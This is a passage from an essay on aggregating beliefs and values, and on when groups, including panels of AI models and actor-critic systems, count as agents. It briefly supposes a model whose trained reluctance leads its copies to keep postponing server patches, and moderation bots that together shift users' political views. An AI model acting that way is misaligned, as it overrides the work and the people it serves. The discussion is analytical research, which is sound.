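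Neither kind of pooling suits members who have seen different evidence. If three models read the same log file and each concludes that the flaw is 90 percent likely to be serious, the panel has no reason to go above 90 percent. If they started at 50 percent and each reached 90 percent from independent evidence, the panel should be almost certain. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities without averaging in such cases, which here gives 99.9 percent. Multiplying the probabilities from three copies of a model that had read the same file would count the same evidence three times.

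*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) gives an example in which all members agree but the group should conclude the opposite. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which, say, one ball in ten is white, look at it and put it back. An observer asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who drew a white ball expects the other person's to be black, and so answers "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is even. Any average of their probabilities would still favour "odd". The two would work this out themselves if they heard each other's answers, which is a reason to let models with different contexts share information before a system pools their answers.

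### Adding up values

In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent assigns a utility to each outcome and picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked what form a group's utilities must take if both the group and its members choose this way. He assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The second assumption is a version of the Pareto principle, by which a group should follow its members when they are unanimous. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

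Under the condition on indifference, the members' expected utilities determine the group's. If one option is a coin toss between two others, its expected utility lies halfway between theirs, for every member and for the group. Because the group's expected utility depends only on the members' and lies halfway whenever theirs do, it must be a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant. The theorem allows negative weights, but if the group also follows its members' unanimous preferences, non-negative weights are enough.

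Summing utilities can give the group a favourite option that is no member's favourite. Suppose a security-focused model assigns utilities of 10, 7 and 0 to installing the patch tonight, at the weekend and never, while an uptime-focused model assigns 0, 7 and 10. With equal weights the totals are 10, 14 and 10, so the group prefers the weekend. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and doubling all of one model's utilities has the same effect as doubling its weight. An engineer who adds up scores from several models is therefore making a choice about values, even without setting explicit weights.

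### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's assumption that everyone agrees on the probabilities is essential. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) drops this assumption in an example where two gentlemen are considering a duel to the death. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, and each is 85 percent sure that he will win. Each man's expected utility from the duel is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, so both prefer to fight.

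Now suppose the pair forms a group by averaging their beliefs and utilities. The average belief is that each has a 50 percent chance of winning. Whoever wins, the average utility is (1 − 5) / 2 = −2, so the group prefers not to fight, even though both members want to.

One can see where the disagreement comes from by evaluating the duel with each combination of beliefs and utilities:

| | First gentleman's beliefs | Second gentleman's beliefs |
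|---|---|---|
| First gentleman's utilities | 0.1 | −4.1 |
| Second gentleman's utilities | −4.1 | 0.1 |

The group's figure of −2 is the average of all four cells, but each gentleman looks only at the cell that combines his own beliefs with his own utilities. A group that mixes beliefs and mixes utilities must also count the other two cells, in which it judges one man's interests by the other man's beliefs.

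The general impossibility arises for the same reason. By Harsanyi's argument, a group that always respects unanimity must evaluate options by a weighted sum of its members' evaluations, so it uses only the cells where beliefs and utilities come from the same person. But a group that maximises expected utility has one set of probabilities and one set of utilities. If these are mixtures of the members', its evaluations also include the cells that combine one member's beliefs with another's utilities. With two members whose beliefs and utilities differ enough, the group can exclude those cells only by taking both its beliefs and its utilities from one member, who is then a dictator.

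Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved a result of this kind for procedures that form the group's beliefs only from the members' beliefs and its values only from their values. If such a procedure adopts beliefs that all members share and never chooses an option when every member prefers another, the group's beliefs are always those of one particular member.

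Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, asked whether any expected-utility preferences for a group with a single fixed set of members would respect unanimity. He did not assume that the group forms its beliefs and values separately. If the group only has to follow unanimous strict preferences, the only possibility is some form of dictatorship. If it must also side with a member who has a strict preference while everyone else is indifferent, no such preferences exist, because even a dictator's preferences would sometimes violate this condition. These results require the members' beliefs and utilities to be sufficiently different. If all members share the same beliefs, for example, Harsanyi's weighted sum still works.

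In a later article, Mongin argues that the group should give up the Pareto principle, because unanimity is spurious and has no authority when the members' reasons conflict. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some hope that it will end the country's old way of life, and others support it only because they are sure that it won't. Models could agree in the same way. One model might put weight on privacy and recommend a patch because it predicts that the patch will delete old logs, while another puts weight on a full audit trail and recommends the patch because it predicts that the logs will survive. A tally would show two votes for the patch, even though at least one of the models has wrongly predicted its effect.

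Gilboa and colleagues restrict the principle, requiring the group to follow its members' unanimous indifference only between options whose relevant probabilities everyone accepts. A group that maximises expected utility meets this condition if and only if both its probabilities and its utilities are linear combinations of its members', and it can then refuse the duel.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, objects that such a group doesn't learn rationally, because with linear pooling its beliefs depend on whether it pools before or after learning. In his version of the duel, the gentlemen find out that one of them doesn't have a superior weapon after all. The group then favours the duel if it pooled its beliefs before the news, but opposes it if it pools them afterwards. He proves that a group that maximises expected utility and updates correctly on shared information must add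 up utilities but pool beliefs logarithmically. The theorem assumes that small changes in the members' preferences never make the group's preferences jump, and that the group respects unanimous indifference at least when its members agree on all probabilities. It doesn't hold when there are exactly two possible states of the world.

Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, weaken the principle in another way. They apply it only in the limit of sequences of options whose probabilities everyone comes closer to agreeing on. The group must still add up utilities, but it can hold any beliefs. This may suit an engineer, who could combine the values of several models and take the probabilities from whichever model has the best record. Such a system would sometimes reject a plan that all its models recommend. Like the panel that votes on premises,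 it would then have a preference that none of its members has, as a result of being consistent.

### Agents made of sub-agents

The same mathematics can describe a single neural network. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) treats an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. A high probability means that the agent both predicts and favours an outcome. The paper models a network as a logarithmic pool of several such sub-agents and examines when every sub-agent is better off in the pool than alone.

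A sub-agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The paper uses this quantity because language models learn to predict text by maximising it. Sub-agent i gains if its average utility is higher when outcomes follow the pool's distribution P than when they follow its own distribution Pᵢ. The set of outcomes must be finite, and every sub-agent must give each outcome a positive probability.

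| Setting | Can every sub-agent gain? |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic pooling of two different sub-agents, two outcomes | No |
| Logarithmic pooling, three or more outcomes | Yes, for some sets of sub-agents |
| Linear pooling, any number of outcomes | No |

With two outcomes, a sub-agent gains only if the pool gives its favourite outcome a higher probability than the sub-agent does. The pooled probability always lies between those of the two sub-agents, so the more confident one loses if they share a favourite, and both lose if their favourites differ.

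With a third outcome, both sub-agents can gain from what they agree on. Suppose one gives three outcomes 90, 8 and 2 percent, and the other gives them 90, 2 and 8 percent. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives about 92, 4 and 4 percent. It is more confident than either sub-agent about the outcome they both favour, and each one's average utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360. Linear pooling gives 90, 5 and 5 percent, and each one's average utility falls to −0.417. Linear pooling can never benefit every sub-agent, because a sub-agent gains only if the pool is less uncertain than it is, as measured by entropy. An average of distributions is at least as uncertain as its members are on average, so it can't be less uncertain than all of them.

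All the sub-agents can gain even when the pool's favourite is nobody's first choice. Suppose two sub-agents each give 26 percent to a different favourite, 24 percent to the same second choice, and 10 percent to each of five other outcomes, which also differ between them. Each gives only one in a million to the other's favourite and to each of the other's five outcomes. The pool then gives the second choice about 98 percent, and each sub-agent's average utility rises from about −1.84 to −1.54.

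Lee and colleagues prove that for some sets of sub-agents, no choice of positive weights lets them all gain. A sub-agent that gains may consist of smaller sub-agents that lose. But if a distribution splits into sub-agents that all strictly gain, so does every distribution close enough to it.

They apply the model to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to have a good trait seems to make the opposite trait easier to bring out. If the weight of a benevolent persona rises while the model's overall behaviour barely changes, and no persona on the same side loses weight, some opposing persona must gain weight to balance it. They also prove that, for small changes of a given size, bringing out the opposing persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than reinforcing the good one alone. The first result depends heavily on overall behaviour staying nearly the same,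 but training usually aims to change it.

Another of their theorems shows that every distribution can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of different sub-agents, so being able to split a network's output in this way is no evidence that the network contains them. Lee and colleagues caution that the personas in their model need not correspond to any identifiable part of a trained network. The theorems apply more directly to a system that averages several models' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, because this averaging is logarithmic pooling and the models are actual components of the system.

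Treating predictions as preferences is also questionable. A weather model that gives rain a probability of 90 percent doesn't favour rain. The assumption is more natural for a model that writes text, since its probabilities determine what it writes. But because one distribution stands for both beliefs and goals, the framework can't represent two gentlemen who want opposite outcomes but agree to a duel because each expects to win. The framework's positive results therefore don't conflict with the impossibility theorems of Mongin and of Hylland and Zeckhauser, which apply to members whose beliefs and values can vary separately.

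## When a consistent group counts as an agent

Consistency alone does not make a group an agent. The prices in a betting market, for example, tend to be consistent. Suppose a bet that pays a dollar if a candidate wins costs 60 cents, and a bet that pays a dollar if the candidate loses costs 30. Anyone who buys both pays 90 cents and is certain to collect a dollar, so traders keep buying until the two prices add up to about a dollar. The prices tend to fit together as well as a careful person's probabilities do, but the market doesn't use them to pursue anything. A panel of models could likewise give consistent answers without having any goals.

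### Criteria for agency

List defines an agent as something with states that represent the world, states that set goals, and the capacity to act on both. Read generously, this definition covers a thermostat, which has a temperature reading, a setting and a switch. Three further criteria help decide when it is right to ascribe such states. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks whether we can usefully predict something by treating it as an agent. List asks whether we could explain its behaviour without treating it as one. Pettit, in 2014, asked whether we can engage with it as we would with a person.

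| | Can we predict it as an agent? | Do we need to explain it as an agent? | Can we engage with it as with a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Yes | Yes, according to List | Yes |
| Thermostat | Yes, but trivially | No | No |
| Market | Only loosely | No | No |
| Panel that returns a single verdict | Hardly | No | No |
| Panel that votes on each next step until the patch is in place | Yes, within its task | Doubtful | Only through a spokesperson whose word binds it |

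### The intentional stance

We take what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards something when we assume that it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. He counts anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system. We can predict a volcano better with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of nature. For an alarm clock, we can use the design stance and assume that it will do what its maker built it to do.

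Firms meet Dennett's criterion easily. An outsider can often predict how a firm will respond to a rival's price cut without knowing who sits on the firm's board. The intentional stance yields one prediction about a thermostat, and the design stance yields it just as well. Dennett places such devices at the bottom end of a continuum and doesn't draw a sharp line above them. Saying what a market "expects" is a convenient way to interpret a price, but predicting where the price will go next requires thinking about what the traders know and want.

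A panel that returns one verdict does too little for "voluminous" prediction. The panel that votes on each next step is different. If the installer fails, we can predict that the system will try again, and if the first server is down, that it will use the second. All these predictions follow from one assumed goal, and we can make them without knowing how any model will vote. (Jørgensen and colleagues have since given the predictive criterion a formal version.)

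How useful the stance is also depends on who is using it. List and Pettit mention that players of the game Pac-Man treat the ghosts as if they wanted to catch him. O'Madagain (2012), in *Group Agents*, objects that this is no reason to think that patterns of pixels have desires, and that the same goes for groups. A programmer who knows the rule by which a ghost chooses its turns doesn't need to assume it has desires. One could reply that the ghosts are very simple agents. It seems more plausible to require that the stance still be useful to someone who knows how the thing works.

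List compares Dennett's criterion with the Turing test, which a machine passes if an observer can't distinguish its behaviour from that of an intelligent agent. One can treat meeting either standard as evidence of agency or as the definition of it. Dennett takes the second view, on which being an intentional system consists in being predictable in the right way. If success is only evidence, other evidence can outweigh it, such as code showing that the system only follows a fixed list of steps.

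### The argument from indispensability

List's argument that some groups really are agents has two premises:

1. We cannot make sense of the behaviour of certain organised collectives unless we ascribe agency to them.
2. If we have to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has that property.

It follows that we have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are agents.

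The evidence for the first premise comes from social science. Economists model firms as rational actors, and scholars of international relations did the same with the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human being does. The second premise applies the general view that we should look to our best scientific theories to find out what exists. Physicists can't explain certain phenomena without gravity and electromagnetic fields, so we have reason to believe both are real. The justification is provisional because theories can change and there may be special reasons to doubt a particular one.

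One objection to the second premise is that scientists often rely on assumptions they know to be false. Engineers can hardly calculate how water flows through a pipe without treating the water as continuous, but they don't conclude that it has no molecules. The assumption that firms are rational agents might be useful but false in the same way. List can reply that the justification is only "provisional", so other evidence can defeat it. Independent evidence of molecules defeats the justification for thinking that water is continuous, and a sceptic would need comparable evidence that firms have no goals.

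The first premise is easier to challenge, because an explanation can be convenient without being indispensable. If a panel of three models answers three yes-or-no questions, an engineer can list all 512 combinations of answers and see what the system does in each. Nobody could do this for the team of 1,000 agents that wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Being able to read a system's code doesn't settle whether such an explanation is indispensable, since the programmer of a chess engine can read every line and still explain a move by saying that the engine was protecting its queen. If indispensability is the criterion, the case for agency gets stronger as systems grow and their tasks become more varied.

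### Engaging with a group as with a person

Pettit set a stricter standard in *How to Tell if a Group is an Agent* (2014). He argued that a group counts as an agent only if people can engage with it as they would with a person, for instance by asking what it thinks, pointing out that it has contradicted itself or holding it to a promise. Watching it from outside isn't enough. A firm qualifies, since a customer can complain that an invoice doesn't match the quotation and expect the firm to correct one of them. The market doesn't qualify, because a trader with a similar complaint would have no one to take it to.

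Whether a statement about a group's plans commits the group depends on who makes it. A journalist who reports that a company will pay its suppliers by Friday may be wrong about the company's plans. Pettit observed in the same year that a spokesperson with authority to commit the company can't use that excuse, because the announcement itself settles what the company intends, and the company breaks its word if the suppliers aren't paid by Friday.

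An engineer could easily attach a language model to a panel and have it announce that "we" will install the patch by Friday. If the model has only read the log and predicted what the panel will do, it is like the journalist. It is a spokesperson in Pettit's sense only if the announcement binds the rest of the system, for example because the software records it in a shared file and later panels have to treat it as settled. A fluent conversation with a multi-model system is therefore weak evidence of agency unless the system's later actions match its statements.

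Pettit's standard seems too strict as a general test of agency. An ant colony would fail it, since nobody can hold a colony to a promise, yet in 2023 Pettit was willing to count such colonies as group agents. The robot that sets bottles upright would also fail. The standard makes more sense as a guide for groups of people, whose behaviour a sceptic can always try to explain by pointing to individuals.

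Pettit answered such sceptics in another article of 2014, *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*. Some of them regard talk of group agency as a metaphor, but that hardly fits a company that signs contracts and has to honour them. Others think the agency really belongs to particular individuals. This may be true of a company whose director decides everything, but not of one whose procedures commit it to conclusions that no director accepts. Still others think social science could do without group agents. Pettit replied that patterns in a group's behaviour are as hard to find by studying its members as patterns in a person's behaviour are by studying neurons. That comparison suits a state better than a small committee, whose members can tell a researcher why they voted as they did.

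### Objections to the theory

In a critical notice of *Group Agency* (2012), Robert Sugden questioned, with good reason, the role of aggregation in the theory. The theorems concern votes on connected propositions, but much of what a firm does results from contracts, budgets and managers' instructions. A firm could be an agent even if nobody had proved a theorem about voting, and a committee with a consistent procedure might never act on its conclusions. The theorems have a more limited role in the theory. They seemed to show that a group with democratic procedures couldn't be rational, so List and Pettit had to find procedures that avoid the problem. O'Madagain also takes this to be the book's principal argument.

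The journal *Episteme* published a symposium on the book in the same year, with replies by List and Pettit. Gerald Gaus contrasted their approach, in which a group reasons its way to consistent judgments, with an "ecological" one inspired by Friedrich Hayek and Vernon Smith, in which sensible results can emerge from rules that nobody worked out in advance. Markets are the standard example. This is compatible with List and Pettit's theory, because a process can produce sensible results without being an agent. Another contribution, *Epistemology in Group Agency* (2012), criticises how the book assesses whether groups find the truth, but suggests that List and Pettit's own methods could meet the criticisms. These criticisms concern how good a group's judgments are, which doesn't settle whether the group is an agent, because an agent can be wrong most of the time.

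Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, describes a puzzle about how a group agent gets started. According to Pettit, a set of individuals becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason at the collective level. This looks circular, because it is hard to see how a group could undertake anything unless it were already an agent. The obvious solution is that the individuals take this step. Five people can jointly agree on a club's constitution, and the club becomes an agent only once its procedures are running. The puzzle doesn't arise for a panel of models, because an engineer sets up the procedure. But unlike a club, which can later amend its own constitution, the panel can change its voting rule only if the engineer has given it a way to do so.

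O'Madagain finds a regress in these procedures. If a group takes connected questions in sequence, the order can determine the result, so the group needs a principled way to choose the order. But any argument for such a principle also has connected parts, which the group must take in some order, and so on without end. Dividing questions among experts leads to a similar regress, because the group must first decide who the experts are. People who know little about a subject are bad at recognising those who know more, even when they pool their judgments. O'Madagain concedes that individuals are no better off, because a person's reasons also run out at some point. In a multi-model system, the engineer stops the regress by fixing the order and assigning the tasks, so the system's judgments are only as sensible as those choices.

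O'Madagain also worries that members may vote for reasons that don't fit together. This hardly matters when a group only has to choose an action that suits everyone. But suppose the question is whether a vaccine causes autism, and one member says yes because it is Tuesday. The others have no reason to take that vote seriously, yet a procedure that only counts votes gives it full weight. Voting on premises doesn't solve the problem, because a member can accept a premise for an absurd reason too. A system whose models must state their reasons for a critic to check is better protected than a panel that only collects answers.

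O'Madagain also objects that a combination of attitudes need not be an attitude, just as a pile of chairs is not a chair. This is a good objection to relying on supervenience alone, because something can depend entirely on its parts and still be of a different type from them. But List and Pettit can appeal to functionalism, according to which a combined judgment is a belief or a goal if it plays that role in what the group does. O'Madagain doubts that anything can have a desire if it has no feelings about how things turn out, and List and Pettit accept that groups are not conscious.

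This last disagreement matters less for predicting a system than for deciding how to treat it. A firm that keeps pursuing a takeover is as dangerous to its target if it feels nothing as if it is conscious. Consciousness is more relevant to whether groups are persons with rights. List and Pettit call group agents persons because they can take on obligations, but would give them rights only where this benefits individual people. *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012), from the same symposium, finds support for legal rights and responsibilities of groups in non-reductionist philosophy of mind, but disputes List and Pettit's account of why granting them is valuable. O'Madagain would rather deny that groups are persons at all. People can found any number of corporations, so if corporations could vote, human votes might count for almost nothing.

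### Discursive dilemmas at the US Supreme Court

Most of this debate relies on invented examples. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* instead examines how American judges have treated Supreme Court decisions that involved a discursive dilemma. Courts are well suited to this kind of study because their members publish their reasons.

The US Supreme Court's best-known discursive dilemma arose in 1949, in *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer*. Five of the nine justices upheld a law that let residents of the District of Columbia sue citizens of other states in federal court. Three of the five thought Congress could pass the law under its power to govern the District, and the other two thought the District counted as a state for this purpose. A majority of the Court rejected each reason, so the Court upheld the law without accepting any ground for doing so.

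The researchers reasoned that if later judges regarded the Court as a rational agent, they would assume it had grounds for its conclusion, and so should treat the ground stated in the leading opinion as no less authoritative than the conclusion the majority supported. If they regarded the Court as a device for counting votes, they should give the majority's conclusion more weight than that ground. The second view fits the theory of the philosopher Kirk Ludwig. He explains a committee's decision by its members' intentions to go along with whichever option wins the vote, and thinks the committee's "mind" can otherwise be almost empty.

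The researchers found 16 decisions in which a majority agreed on a legal reason but not on the premises behind it. They combined an earlier catalogue with a search by OpenAI's o3 model, and checked the search results by hand. Two of the decisions were too recent for the citation database, which left 14. Another model, GPT-5, classified each later reference to these decisions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers left out the neutral references. For each decision, they then compared the average score of the reason that had majority support with the scores of two premises, one from the plurality opinion (the leading opinion on the winning side) and one from a concurrence (a separate opinion that reached the same result).

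| Majority-supported reason compared with | Cases where it scored higher | Lower | Equal | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise of the plurality | 9 | 3 | 2 | 0.034 |
| Premise of the concurrence | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0.030 |

Both advantages were statistically significant in the researchers' main test, which also takes the size of the differences into account (p-values of about 0.04 and 0.01). They concluded that later judges attribute the Court's decisions to what a majority of its members supported, not to a rational mind of the Court's own. They think judgment aggregation theory is about how to design institutions and has no bearing on whether group minds exist.

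The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Both tests were one-sided, meaning they looked only for an advantage of the majority-supported reason. A two-sided test of the comparison with the plurality would give a p-value of about 0.08. When the researchers tested both comparisons together with a simpler method that only counts cases, the result was not significant at the 5 percent level. The majority-supported reason scored higher than both premises in only seven of the 14 cases. The differences are also small. If a positive reference counts as 1 and a negative one as −1, a difference of 0.034 amounts to fewer than two extra positive references in a hundred. If only majorities created precedent, one might expect a much larger gap.

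A defender of group agency can also deny that the theory makes the prediction. List and Pettit argue that a group can be rational if it adopts a suitable procedure, not that every group facing a dilemma has adopted one. In the *Tidewater* case the Court did nothing to reconcile its members' reasons, so the theory doesn't predict that the Court had a coherent set of them. It may have reached a conclusion without settling the reasons for it, which is one way to escape the impossibility theorem. The drawback is that List often cites courts as examples of group agents, and on this account they are only patchy ones.

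In *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, Rich and Knowlton (2025) give another reason not to generalise from courts. A court's majority on the outcome decides who wins, but its majorities on particular legal questions can also bind later courts, even if they support the opposite outcome. A court can therefore preserve both sets of votes, whereas a city council that has to open or close a road must act on one of them. A legislature can't do what courts do either. If a party with 40 of 100 seats wants a moderate rise in hospital funding, while one rival wants a large rise and the other wants a cut, no law passes until two parties compromise, and that law carries no dissenting opinion. Rich and Knowlton conclude that courts are probably group agents, but of an unusual kind.

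They also describe an American rule for decisions in which no set of reasons has a majority. Later courts should rely only on the points where the opinions that supported the outcome overlap. A judge who gives less weight to a premise with minority support may simply be following this rule. The researchers could reply that the rule is evidence of how lawyers think of the Court. A better test might use groups that have to state a single position, such as company boards, but few of these publish what each member thought about each premise.

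### Models as members

List and Pettit's groups consist of agents who accept their roles. List thinks AI systems can be intentional agents too, though he suspects that some of the simpler ones are better viewed as advanced tools. Language models are a contested case. A model that works for hours on a proof, tries another route when one fails and checks its results is easy to predict from the intentional stance. But the same model will pursue almost any goal its instructions describe, and can argue for opposite conclusions in different conversations. This suggests the goals belong more to a particular run of the model, with its instructions and notes, than to the model itself. An observer has much less reason to ascribe a goal to a model that answers one yes-or-no question and stops.

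The theorems about consistency hold whether or not the members are agents. They require only that each member supply a set of answers, which a questionnaire or a row of sensors could do. The risk of manipulation depends more on agency, since a member has to care about the outcome or have learned to influence it.

Whether a system has an irreducible goal depends on whether its models have goals themselves. If they have none, any goal of the system is trivially one that no model holds. The system would then be a single agent built from parts that are not agents. A person who wants tea is also such an agent, since their neurons don't want tea, and nobody calls the person a group agent for that reason. The claim that a group has a goal of its own is more striking when its members have goals and none of them shares the group's.

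### Whether copies count separately

It isn't obvious how many members a system has if it runs several copies of one model. For the purposes of the theorems, each running copy is a member. Copies with different contexts can disagree, so three of them can produce the patch case just as three different models can. If the copies see the same input and always give the same answer, a panel of three will always give the answer that one copy would give alone.

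The more the copies make the same mistakes, the less combining their estimates improves accuracy. Suppose n copies each estimate the downtime, their errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. Three copies with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore about as accurate as 1.2 independent estimators, and a thousand copies with a correlation of 0.5 are about as accurate as two.

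Copies also complicate anonymity, the condition that all votes count equally. Suppose a panel consists of models A, B and C, and an engineer adds two more copies of A. If the copies of A always agree, they hold three of the five votes and decide every outcome, even though all votes still count equally. Giving each distinct model one vote would prevent this, but would lose information if the copies had examined different evidence. The problem resembles O'Madagain's worry about corporations that could vote, except that copying a model takes much less effort than founding a company.

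A trait that all the copies share can also be mistaken for a system-level goal. Suppose training has left a model reluctant to restart servers. A panel of its copies might keep postponing patches even though no instruction mentions restarts and each copy gives a different reason for waiting. The reluctance would look like a goal that had emerged from the group, although every copy had it from the start. An engineer could check for this by having a single copy make the whole decision in the same situations and seeing whether it also postpones the patch.

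## A causal test for collective agency

Dennett counts something as an agent if we can usefully predict it by treating it as one, but this criterion doesn't specify which predictions matter. Past behaviour alone can be misleading. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

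Jørgensen and colleagues apply this idea to groups. They compare a detailed model that includes every member with a simpler one that replaces the members with a single rational agent. They then consider changes to the situation, such as taxing the members or altering the effects of their actions. If the simpler model correctly predicts how the group responds to such changes, the group is a collective agent with the goal assigned to the single agent.

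*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of moderation bots on a social network that might together shift users' political views, although each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted content. If something pushed users' views back and the bots then changed their behaviour to compensate, that would be stronger evidence that they had a political goal than a steady shift alone, which could be a side effect.

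### Agents in a causal game

A causal game is a diagram whose arrows show what influences what in a situation. Some of its variables are decisions, some are utilities that the decision makers try to maximise, and the rest are matters of chance. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a worker, either hard-working or lazy, who decides whether to go to university. A firm sees the worker's education but not their temperament, and decides whether to offer them a job.

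Jørgensen and colleagues use a version with a second layer, in which each variable has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. The mechanism for temperament is the share of workers who are hard-working, and the mechanism for a decision is the decision maker's policy. Suppose nobody goes to university, so the firm learns nothing from a worker's education. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. If a share p of workers are hard-working, hiring is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) on average and rejecting is worth −p, so the firm should hire if p is above one third. If p falls from 40 percent to 20 percent, a rational firm stops hiring, so unlike the rock, it adjusts its policy when another mechanism changes.

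Formally, a context is a setting of every mechanism except the decision maker's own. A rationality relation specifies, for each context, which policies a rational agent with a given utility function could choose. The most common is best response, which allows a policy if and only if no other policy has a higher expected utility in that context. A decision maker is an agent, relative to a rationality relation and a utility function, if the relation allows its policy in every context. It is a non-trivial agent if it also responds differently to the same inputs in at least two contexts.

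The definition of an agent is very easy to satisfy if any utility function is allowed. If the utility is constant, all policies are equally good, so even the rock is perfectly rational. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a model with a constant utility makes no false predictions, but only because its predictions are empty. The rock isn't a non-trivial agent, since it never responds to anything. But a machine that responded to every change in some pointless way would count as a non-trivial agent, because a constant utility allows pointless responses too. Passing the test is therefore informative only if the assumed goal rules out most of what the group could have done.

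### When a simple model can replace a detailed one

A mechanised abstraction is a simple model that produces the same results as a detailed one, including the results of interventions on mechanisms. It requires a translation, τ, that turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, for example by adding up the emissions of a country's factories. It also requires a second translation, ω, that does the same for interventions.

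One can then predict the effect of an intervention y in two ways. One can make the intervention in the detailed model and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and make it in the simple model. The simple model is an abstraction if both ways always lead to the same result:

P(τ(V) after y) = P*(V* after ω(y))

Here V and V* are the variables of the detailed model and the simple one, and P and P* are the probabilities that the two models give. The equation has to hold for every intervention that ω covers and when nobody intervenes. If the detailed model has several equilibria, the simple one must have a matching set. The abstraction is strong if, in addition, every possible setting of the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to some intervention in the detailed model.

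A group is a collective agent if there is an abstraction in which a single agent takes the place of its members.

### The actor and the critic

An actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, has the goal of getting high reward, but neither of its two components has that goal. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, whether or not that prediction is right. The critic's utility depends only on its accuracy (it is minus the squared difference between the prediction and the reward), so it does just as well by correctly predicting a low reward as a high one.

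Suppose such a system decides whether to restart a server now or wait. Restarting now leaves the server running 60 percent of the time, and waiting leaves it running 80 percent of the time. The system receives a reward of 1 with 90 percent probability if the server is running and 10 percent if it isn't. The critic therefore predicts an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 for restarting and 0.74 for waiting, so the actor waits. The table compares the actor and critic with a single agent that maximises reward.

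| Intervention | Critic's prediction for restarting | Critic's prediction for waiting | Actor's choice | Single agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.74 | Wait | Wait |
| Restarting now works 95% of the time | 0.86 | 0.74 | Restart | Restart |
| The rewards for a running and a failed server are swapped | 0.42 | 0.26 | Restart | Restart |
| Restarting now works 95% of the time, but someone freezes the critic's predictions | 0.58 | 0.74 | Wait | Restart |

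In the first three rows, the pair does what the single agent would do. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all such changes to the rewards and the effects of the actions. In their Proposition 17, the model with one reward-maximising agent is a strong abstraction of the model with an actor and a critic. No component holds the system-level goal, so it is irreducible in the sense used so far, even though an engineer designed the pair to achieve it.

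The last row shows that the actor alone doesn't pursue reward. It also shows a limit of the abstraction, which doesn't represent tampering with the critic. If someone rigged the critic's predictions, the pair would pursue whatever the critic rated highly.

The proof also assumes that the critic predicts the reward correctly for both actions. The critic's utility doesn't guarantee this, because it only penalizes errors about the action the actor takes. If the critic correctly predicted 0.58 for restarting but wrongly predicted 0 for waiting, changing its predictions wouldn't raise its utility as long as the actor kept restarting, and the pair would be stuck with restarting, the worse action. In practice, the pair pursues reward only if it tries enough actions for the critic to learn about them.

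Kenton and colleagues had studied the same actor-critic system four years earlier. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, and they give a procedure for finding agents by intervening on mechanisms. The procedure finds two agents in this system, an actor that maximises the critic's prediction and a critic that minimises the error in that prediction. This helped with a puzzle raised by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A seemingly reasonable diagram of the system shows the critic as the only agent, and a standard graphical test then implies that the system has no incentive to influence the reward, though in practice it clearly tries to. Kenton and colleagues replied that this diagram leaves out the actor, and that a coarser diagram with one reward-maximising agent would also be accurate. They gave no argument for the second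 claim, but Proposition 17 now provides one.

### Why a shared goal is not enough

One might expect any group whose members want the same thing to be a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give a simple counterexample with two players, which we can adapt to the patch case. Two models each manage one of a pair of linked servers and decide whether to restart it tonight or at the weekend. Both have the same utility:

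| | Model 2 restarts tonight | Model 2 restarts at the weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 restarts tonight | 1 | 0 |
| Model 1 restarts at the weekend | 0 | 2 |

A single agent in charge of both servers would restart them at the weekend. The two AI models might do the same, but they might also both restart tonight, because if each expects the other to restart tonight, neither can do better by switching alone. The detailed model therefore has two pure-strategy equilibria and the simple model has one. This means the simple model isn't an abstraction of the detailed one, since it would wrongly predict that the pair never settles for the worse option.

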